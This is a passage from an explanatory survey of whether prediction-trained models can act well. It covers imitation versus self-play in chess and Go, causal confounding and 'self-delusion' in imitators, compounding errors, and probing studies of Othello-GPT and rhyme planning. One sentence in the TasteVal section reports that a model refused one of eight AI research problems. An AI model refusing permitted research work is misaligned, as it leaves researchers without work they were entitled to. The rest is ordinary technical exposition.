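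Good predictions also did not always produce a win. When several moves had a predicted chance of winning near 100%, the network sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and drew the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose the move in such positions.

### Outplaying the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks only on human games. They gave the networks the text of Lichess games to predict, without the board or the rules, and excluded players above a chosen rating. The networks trained with rating limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

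This depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how a network turns probabilities into choices. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts that move. Close to 0, it always plays the likeliest one. At a temperature of 1 a perfect imitator cannot beat its best teacher. If each of k players is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, the imitator's expected score is

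R = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k,

and an average is never higher than its largest member.

A low temperature removes this limit by turning the average into a vote. Take a position with one good move and three blunders, and three players who each have a different weakness:

| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blunder A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
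| Blunder B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Blunder C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose every player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of several blunders. A network that learns the players' average behavior also finds the good move 40% of the time if it plays at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, it finds the good move almost every time, because each blunder is less likely than the good move.

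If all three players are prone to Blunder A, its average probability is 0.6. At low temperature, the network then plays it every time, which makes it worse than any of the three players. Voting also cannot produce a move that nobody plays, since a probability of zero stays at zero at any temperature.

The experiments fit this account. Lowering the temperature improved the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with large gains in a few positions and little change in most. The network that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, and in positions common enough to measure, that group's moves did vary less. They also say that removing errors is not evidence that a network can find solutions beyond those of human experts. AlphaGo Zero did find such solutions, including a corner sequence in Go that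 it came to choose over the ones professionals use. Silver and Sutton's claim that human data limit performance therefore needs a small correction, because the limit is the players' combined knowledge, which can be well above any one player's.

### Conditions that favour each route

Sutton's argument from history relies on cases like Go, which met all the conditions for self-play to work. The rules served as a perfect simulator, the reward was unambiguous, and the list of legal moves was short. The learner also always had an opponent of its own strength, so it could win about half its games from the start. StarCraft also has a perfect simulator and a clear reward, but self-play from scratch failed there. This suggests that the number of possible actions and the length of useful strategies matter as much as the simulator and the reward.

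Open-ended work in the world rarely meets all of these conditions:

- *A perfect simulator.* A proof checker is one for formal mathematics, and a computer can run a program as often as a learner likes. Nobody has a simulator that shows how a patient will respond to a new drug or how a customer will take a price rise.
- *A clear reward.* A proof is valid or it isn't. The value of a research plan or a change in school policy may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about it then.
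- *A small action space.* This fails almost everywhere. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible reports of 1,000 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A learner that began by writing at random would never produce a report worth rewarding.

A large action space is the strongest reason to begin with human records wherever they exist, and developers of language models do so before they apply reinforcement learning. But imitation needs many demonstrations, as Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, and many kinds of work leave written results but few records of the individual steps. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play kept the learner near strategies that work, but it also discouraged strategies that no person had tried.

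## Boxes and causal graphs: acting on a model learned from recordings

Stockfish could score moves that nobody had played because the rules of chess determine what follows each one. Recordings of most other activities come without such rules, and the people in them often acted on knowledge that the recording leaves out. Once it starts to act, a model that has learned only from such recordings can mispredict what its actions will achieve and end up in situations that the recorded people never met.

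### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), is the chance of y among the cases in which x occurred. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), is the chance of y if somebody sets x, overriding whatever normally determines it. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether yesterday's headache would have passed without the aspirin. Pearl lists seven tasks that he thinks systems cannot do if they learn only associations.

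The first two levels can differ widely. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an invented disease. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to it. Every resistant patient who takes a certain drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. High blood pressure occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in none of the others. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it.

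Out of 1,000 patients, 290 get the drug, and 215 of these (74%) are resistant and survive. If the doctors gave the drug to all 1,000, only the 250 resistant patients would survive.

| | Survival in the records, P(y \| x) | Survival if all patients had the same treatment, P(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 74% | 25% |
| No drug | 32% | 40% |

A model that predicted these records perfectly would be right about treated patients as long as the doctors kept choosing whom to treat. A planner that used the same forecasts to choose treatments would give everyone the drug and cut overall survival from 44% to 25%. A behavioural clone that could see blood pressure would do as well as the doctors. Adding blood pressure to the model would also correct its forecasts. Among patients without high blood pressure, 1.6% of those who took the drug survived, and the same share would survive if doctors treated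 them all.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that records alone can never determine the effect of every intervention. For any set of causal mechanisms, another set would produce exactly the same records but respond differently to some intervention. In one of their examples, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The drug may do nothing, or it may be able to cure a quarter of all patients, all of whom happened to go untreated. In the second case, treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. No number of such records can show which explanation is true.

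Causal inference from records is still possible despite the proof. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that assumptions about which variables can influence which others often make it possible to answer interventional questions from observational records, and they spend much of their chapter showing how. But the learner needs a source for these assumptions, which can amount to a lot of information. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the system's size. These are worst cases, and ordinary text may be much easier to learn from.

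### An expert who knows where the prize is

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. Let *θ* be the box with the prize, *a* the box the expert opens, and *o* the outcome. The records include *a* and *o* but not *θ*, and the expert wins in every record.

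Now engineers train a model to predict these records and let it choose a box itself. Nobody tells it where the prize is. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks at random:

P(a = 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Suppose it picks box 1. To forecast the outcome, it does what worked in training and infers the location of the prize from the action. The expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 0. Therefore

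P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1.

The calculation for box 2 is the same, so the model is certain of the prize whichever box it opens. But its choice was the toss of a coin, and a coin toss has no connection with where the prize is. The correct forecast leaves the probabilities for θ where they were before the choice:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = ½.

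The two formulas differ only in the weights. Conditioning on the action uses P(θ | a), which treats the action as evidence about θ. Intervening uses P(θ), because an action set from outside does not depend on the prize, as the expert's action did. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of conditioning here self-delusion, since the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. More records would not correct the mistake, because the forecast of 1 is already exactly right for every game the expert played.

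The problem disappears if the context includes the prize's location. If the model reads "the prize is in box 1" before it chooses, it correctly copies the expert and opens box 1. Both formulas then give the same forecast, P(o | θ, a) = P(o | θ, do(a)), because the action reveals nothing more about θ. If the model opened box 2 by accident, both would give the prize a probability of 0. A full view of the situation often has the same effect. A driver's reasons for braking are mostly visible through the windscreen, so Ortega and colleagues' problem should be mild for a driving model with a good camera, but it is worse for a model that reads a doctor's orders without the patient's chart.

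The drug and box examples both involve a hidden cause, but Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from ordinary confounding. Confounding misleads someone estimating an effect from records, whereas self-delusion arises while the model is running, when its own output becomes part of the history it predicts from.

### Why one delusion leads to more

In the box game, the false certainty doesn't lower the model's chance of winning, because no blind player can win more than half the time. It does harm when the model has further choices to make. Ortega and colleagues worked out what an ideal imitator would do over 20 rounds with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best, and plays it in 60% of rounds and each of the others in 10%.

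Suppose the imitator gives machine 3 a 20% chance of being the best, happens to play it first, and wins nothing. The loss should lower that chance to about 8%. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, the chance rises to 33%, because an expert's choice of machine 3 would be stronger evidence for the machine than a single loss is against it. The imitator is then more likely to play machine 3 again, and it will count that choice as further evidence. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of this imitator, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. A version that treated its choices as interventions tried several machines in each of its three runs and ended up playing mostly the best one.

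A language model has the same difficulty when it treats its own words as evidence. People who write about what is on a menu have usually read it, so in ordinary text their statements are good evidence of what it contains. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses "cheeseburgers". The customer corrects it to tacos and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Markers that show who wrote which words make it possible for a model to distinguish its own guesses from reports by people who knew. A base model has had little chance to learn to use these markers, because it wrote almost none of its training text.

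The box example also shows a limit of prompting. A prompt that describes an expert with a perfect record, like Sutskever's imaginary person of great insight, does not improve the box model, because the expert won by knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues object on similar grounds to methods that ask a predictor for the actions that led to a chosen goal, since writing the goal into the prompt gives no information about the hidden cause.

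Their remedy is to let the model act during training. After each of its actions, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Over many tasks, the model learns to discount its own choices and attend to their results. Reinforcement learning can supply a similar correction without an expert. Fixed recordings cannot, because if the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

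### Small errors in long tasks

Self-delusion could occur even in a model that had learned the expert's habits exactly. Drift, which Pomerleau anticipated with his shifted images, starts from errors in copying the expert. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the damage from these errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, for as long as it stays in situations the expert visited, and that the task has T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the clone somewhere it knows nothing about, and every later step fails too. A mistake at the first step costs T steps, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected loss is therefore at most

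ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

With one mistake per thousand steps, the loss is up to about 5 steps in a task of 100 steps and about 20 in a task of 200, so doubling the length quadruples the maximum loss. If the clone could get back on course within a fixed number of steps, the loss would grow only in proportion to the task's length. Ross and Bagnell proposed starting with the expert in control and gradually handing over to the learner, so that the learner trains on situations it has brought about. They tested this on a kart-racing game and on Mario Bros.

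Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the worst case is less common than the bound suggests. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in next-token prediction. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one network supplies the policy for every step, then for a given number of recordings the clone's shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than its square. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall relative to task length did not increase as the tasks got longer.

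Two things limit this reassurance. Quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices are partly random, as a writer's are. Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner could represent the expert's policy if it had enough data. The learner in the box game could not, because the expert's choice depends on something the learner never sees.

LeCun's argument about accumulating errors in language models is starker. In a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

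P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

At one error per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that the flaw is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still called such models doomed at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

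The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts an interview in which LeCun granted that independence is a strong assumption. The interviewer, the podcaster Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

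In Miranda's alternative, a model that goes off track has some chance of getting back at every step. Suppose the model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each step and, once off, returns with probability 0.05. Its chance of being on track then levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, however long the task is. To find out which curve fits real systems, Miranda proposes pairing a model with a proof checker, which rejects a bad step and lets the model try another.

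Recovery depends on a sign of error, such as a rejected proof step, a failed test or a contradiction. The model must also give that sign more weight than its own earlier words, and self-delusion makes drift worse by working against this. For example, a model writing commentary on a chess game might mention the capture of a queen that is still on the board. Published commentaries rarely contain that mistake, so a pure predictor is likely to continue as if the queen were gone. But text also contains many corrections, in mathematical drafts, forum arguments and accounts of debugging. To predict these, a model has to learn what it looks like when somebody notices an error.

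### Recordings of people finding things out

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) accept that observation alone does not reveal what actions do, but argue that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". A report of an experiment describes an intervention and its result, so a learner who only reads it still gets interventional data. A learner might therefore pick up from recordings a method for finding out what causes what, and later use it on a system it has never seen.

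They tested this with five variables, A to E, each of which may influence others. For every episode, software generated a new causal graph with new strengths and new amounts of noise. The player first had five steps to experiment, and at each step it could force one variable to −4 or +4 and see what happened to the rest. It then had to make a named variable as large as possible. The expert in the recordings forced each variable in turn, worked out the graph and chose the best action. A network learned from these recordings by behavioural cloning alone.

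Lampinen and colleagues made sure that D never influenced E in the training recordings, even through other variables, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test, the strongest influence on E always ran through D. The network therefore had to act on D to raise E, which was never the right action in its training data. The network's design gave each variable its own input and its own actions, so what it learned about A and B did not automatically carry over to D and E.

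The network earned close to the best possible reward on these new graphs. Simple rules can earn a good deal as well, so Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four such rules:

- *Two correlational rules* act on the variable with the steepest statistical relationship to the target. One looks at each variable separately, and the other controls for the rest.
- *Two experimental rules* use the results of the five experiments crudely. One repeats the action that left the target highest. The other takes the action that changed the target most, and reverses it if the change was downward.

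The network agreed with the optimal choice significantly more often than with any of these rules. Lampinen and colleagues also tested strictly linear causal effects, which suit the correlational rules. The rules came closer to the optimum, but the network still matched the optimal choice better than it matched the rules.

In a further test, Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and testing, so the network could only watch the variables change on their own. Watching was better than nothing, but the network did much worse than when it could intervene, even on the kinds of graph it had trained on. The recordings had therefore taught the network how to discover the causes at work in a new graph. They had not given it the causes themselves, and Pearl's argument implies that they could not.

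The network avoids the problem in the box game because its expert starts out ignorant of the graph. The expert begins with a random variable and goes through the others in order, whatever the graph is, so a network that imitates it doesn't mistake its own actions for evidence about the graph. The expert's final choice depends on results that the network can also see. In a repeated box game, the equivalent expert would open a box at random, find the frog and open the other box next time. A clone would do just as well. Recordings of somebody who had to find the answer are a better guide to action than recordings of somebody who already knew it, even if the person who already knew it succeeds more often.

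The network also learned to choose which variables to examine. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the expert experimented only on those. The network then experimented correctly on sets of five that had not appeared in training.

The network needed to train on a variety of graph structures to generalise. The main experiment drew its training episodes from 1,277 structures. With 428, the network generalised less well, and with 195 it did poorly on the withheld direction and got worse as training continued.

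### A language model with a magic wand

Lampinen and colleagues next used a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The player earns a reward for picking the object that differs from the others in one of these features, but isn't told which feature matters. In three practice rounds, the player can use a magic wand to make one object unique in one feature, then pick it to see whether it earns the reward. In the final round, the player has no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

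They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model from DeepMind, a text version of the game. This is close to a direct test of whether predicting text can yield a usable strategy. The prompt contained four example games, and in each the feature that mattered was one of two, say colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which the third feature, texture, mattered.

Chinchilla could find and use the third feature only if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both. An explanation might be that the rewarded feature could not be colour, since picking the uniquely coloured object earned nothing. Without explanations or reasoning, Chinchilla had some success with the two features from the examples but failed to extend the method to the third.

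Explanations may help because they state the hidden cause outright, as the note about the prize does in the box game. In an experiment that supports this, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on recordings in which the rewarded object always stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Networks that also had to predict explanations about either shape or texture later chose objects by whichever feature the explanations described. Text is full of explanations, which action logs and video usually lack.

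Chinchilla had a lot of help, however. It selected each action from a short list, and the software assumed that it would pick the object it had just changed. Lampinen and colleagues had tried ten prompts and kept the one that worked best on games with the two familiar features. The examples also had to test colour, shape and texture in that order. Chinchilla did far worse when texture was the withheld feature and the player in the examples stopped experimenting after the first success. None of those examples included a test of texture, or more than one failed experiment.

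Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Their graphs are small and contain no feedback loops, only a few experiments are possible, and they built each network with the right number of inputs and actions for its task. They expect a model trained interactively to develop more robust strategies than one trained without interaction, and they do not argue that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding is harmless.

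### Choosing experiments in AI research

A researcher can try every variable once when there are only five, but has to choose which experiments to run when there are thousands of possibilities and a limited budget. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well current models make these choices on eight research problems in AI, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard for judging the models.

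The main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match an expert's score. A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, on the seven problems it did not refuse. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months.

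Like other current models, Opus 5.5 did not learn from passive data alone, and Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining and later training. Their result shows that a system that began as a text predictor can choose experiments well. Chinchilla's results on a much simpler game remain the better evidence of what pretraining does by itself.

The long runs are also relevant to LeCun's formula, because progress late in a run would be rare if an early mistake could never be repaired. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, improved its chosen solution after the thirtieth hour in 43% of its runs, and the older GPT-5 did so in 21%.

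Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to forecast the results of 1,173 experiments from descriptions of them, given the earlier results from the same run. This directly tests whether models can predict what an intervention will do. Always guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and the randomness of training makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The models' error is about halfway between the two.

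The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The problems also gave an unusually clear signal of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance.

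The models' success also did not depend on original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 submitted solutions against the published literature, and it found no new structural components in any of them. Most of the better solutions combined known methods. The human experts' solutions contained no new components either.

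## Othello-GPT and later probes: what predictors represent inside

Chinchilla's results in the wand game concern its behaviour, and a network can behave well for several reasons. Researchers have to examine a network's activations to learn whether prediction has led it to represent the situation that produced its data. They have done this most closely in a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello.

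### A network trained on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the squares played does not directly show each disc's current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from such lists. They treated each game as a sentence and each of the 60 playable squares as a word. They did not give the network the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on about 112,000 championship games between people and another on 20 million games in which software chose legal moves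 at random.

On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on random games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the 0.01% error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network after removing every game that began with one particular opening move. There are four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

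They then froze the network and trained probes to report whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. A probe's only input was the network's activations in one layer after the latest move. A linear probe adds up the activations with fixed weights, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues also probed an untrained network, because even random weights pass on some information about which moves were played. These are the error rates in each network's best layer:

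| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could read almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, which is evidence against the concern, raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe might have worked out the board on its own.

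A stronger test is to change the network's internal representation of the board and see whether its predictions change to match. Suppose it is black's turn, and a row contains, in order, an empty square, two white discs and a black disc. Black can play on the empty square. If the black disc were white, that row would no longer make the move legal, because nothing would enclose the two white discs. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. They had to repeat the edit in each later layer, because those layers used unedited information about earlier moves and partly restored the old colour. They did not change the list of moves given to the network.

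If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, they compared these with the network's top ten predictions and counted every wrong inclusion and omission. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In 1,000 further cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network must have been working out legal moves from the edited colours.

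Random play is unusually good data for this purpose because the software's choices among legal moves did not depend on private knowledge, as the expert's did in the box game, and because it reached positions that good players avoid. This version's success is therefore close to a best case for learning from passive data.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. The same internal signal therefore means "black" at one move and "white" at the next. A linear probe for black gives the signal the same weight at every move, so it gains little from it. A nonlinear probe can combine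 the signal with whose turn it is.

When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to report "mine", "yours" or "empty", accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6% in the best layer. Editing also became simpler. Each answer corresponds to a direction v in the space of activations, so they could change a square by adding a multiple of that direction:

x′ = x + αv,

where x is the original activations and α sets the size of the push. Flipping a disc in this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc, by pushing toward "empty", cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

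Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later proposed a definition of a world model that requires a simple probe, and this result provides one. The result also means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something, since the researcher may have used the wrong description of it when designing the probe.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned to play and to represent the board, and their board features were highly similar. The main experiments did not edit these representations, so they add evidence that networks represent the board, but not that networks use the representation.

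### What a probe can and cannot show

A network can contain information that it does not use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of different depths. Even a one-layer network predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover the state of about 90% of the board's squares from its activations. When they edited the network's internal representation of the board, the predictions changed to match in a four-layer network but not in one-layer networks.

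The same gap can appear between layers of one network. Probes read the board almost perfectly from the last two layers of the eight-layer version, but edits there had no effect. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the board in its middle layers.

A network that uses the board may not use it for every prediction. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a cruder method may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it combines several methods.

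Editing a network's internal representations can show that it uses information for the task it was trained on, but not whether that information is in a form that a new task could use. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did not need to learn which moves win. A system that used its internal representation of the board to choose good moves would still have to learn how to judge a position. Because the representation is linear, additional layers should be able to read it easily, as Andreas's case for pretraining requires. Transfer tests check this by training Othello networks on new questions about the same boards.

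An accurate probe also does not guarantee that the representation is coherent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board (recounted in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*).

Cao and colleagues looked for information about how the board changes as well as its current state. They inserted illegal moves into games and trained linear probes to detect them. The probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, as well as three types of violation: playing on an occupied square, enclosing no discs, and making a move that only the opponent could have made.

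Cao and colleagues also tried a detector that needed no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and compares the shifts just before a move with those that follow it. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results bear on the stronger sense of "world model", because the rules determine which board can follow which. But Cao and colleagues did not edit the activations, so the results do not show that Othello-GPT uses this information when it predicts.

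### Many local rules instead of one procedure

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) suggest, as their best guess, that Othello-GPT works out the board by combining many independent rules, each of which concerns a small part of the board and may be wrong. They argue that it does not go through the moves in order, placing each disc and turning over whatever it encloses, as a person working from a list of moves would.

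One rule found in the network pushes it toward marking B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when somebody plays A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which may help because corner squares are almost never legal moves early in a game.

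The network's last steps look similar. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron that nearly always fires when the board contains that pattern or another that permits the same move, and rarely fires otherwise. Switching off such neurons generally reduced the probability of that move and hardly affected the others. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a way to automate the search.

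If this is right, Othello-GPT infers the board by combining many unreliable rules rather than by updating a single record after each move. Lin and colleagues suggest that its rare illegal predictions, which a short program would never make, may come from positions these rules handle badly.

Readers of their post replied that any fast parallel computation would look like this. A program that checks legal moves with a few loops also makes the processor run a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, an observer might see only a collection of unrelated rules. Othello-GPT has to do much of its work in parallel because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, too few to update the board move by move.

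One reader proposed settling the matter by counting the list of rules as an algorithm if a short description generates all of it. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a later attempt to reverse-engineer the network, uses rules that share a template, in which each rule specifies a square, a direction and the number of discs to turn over before reaching that square. Rules of that kind would have a short description, but the ones about A4 and the move number do not fit the template.

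The objection concerns how the network computes the board state, so it doesn't undermine the probing and editing results. It matters more for Sutskever's argument, because a predictor that assembles the right state from thousands of approximate rules will be reliable where its data were dense but may fail where they were thin, with no outward sign of the difference. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games on a 64-square board, and no language model has comparable coverage of the world.

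### Places, dates and the spelling of names

*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, a 2023 paper by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, applied similar probes to language models. They gave Llama-2 base models the names of places, historical figures and works of art, among other things. Linear probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died, from the models' activations. These models had only been pretrained, so predicting text was enough to produce something like a map and a timeline.

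Such coordinates describe fixed facts, and a probe's ability to read them does not show that the model uses them to plan a journey. Place names also contain clues to location, so anyone can guess roughly where a town is if its name ends in "-ovo". A probe's score therefore means little unless we know how accurate predictions from the input alone would be.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring every probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

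U = (probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe explains 60% of the variation in latitude, and the ceiling is 90%. If spelling alone explains 10%, the probe recovers 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, of the gap between spelling and the ceiling. If spelling explains 50%, the probe recovers only 25%. Garg reexamined four well-known sets of probing results, on geography, the Othello board, truth, and the demographics of a model's users. Some held up, but the input text largely explained others.

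A probe's score can also fall because the ceiling has fallen, even if the network represents the quantity just as well. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several invented studies, then tested them on noisier ones. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the noisier data were less informative. The ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

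### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Besides existing facts such as a board position or a latitude, a model can represent a plan for something it has not yet written. Plans are fairly easy to find in rhyming poetry because the rhyme word comes at the end of the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

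Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that this evidence comes from a few examples in a single closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model had also been trained further after pretraining, so the evidence can't isolate the effect of training on prediction. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including both base and instruction-tuned versions.

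They divided planning into two parts. Forward planning represents the rhyme in advance, and backward planning uses that representation to choose words that lead to the rhyme. To test forward planning, they averaged a model's activations for opening lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new opening line. For example, they steered Gemma2 9B from rhymes in "-ing" toward rhymes in "-ight", and its second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

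The test for backward planning removed the first line and the final word, then had the model finish what was left, such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which already suggests "light". All the models, including the base models, restored the original rhyme more often than chance. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones, and tuned models higher than base models.

However, changing the last word of the first line is a poor test of forward planning. A model with no plan could attend to that word at the end of the second line, so the edit would still change the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities by examining activations at the line break. Probes could decode the coming rhyme there in many models, and more easily in larger ones. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme.

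In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in any other model Ma and Rui tested, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those models kept relying on the rhyme word itself. The rhyme could also be decoded at the line break, but, as in the one-layer Othello network, the information there went unused. Ma and Rui do not specify whether their models had only been pretrained, but Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break in both the base and tuned versions of Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Predicting text can therefore produce a plan that the network acts on, at least for rhymes, although most of the models tested did not form one at the line break.

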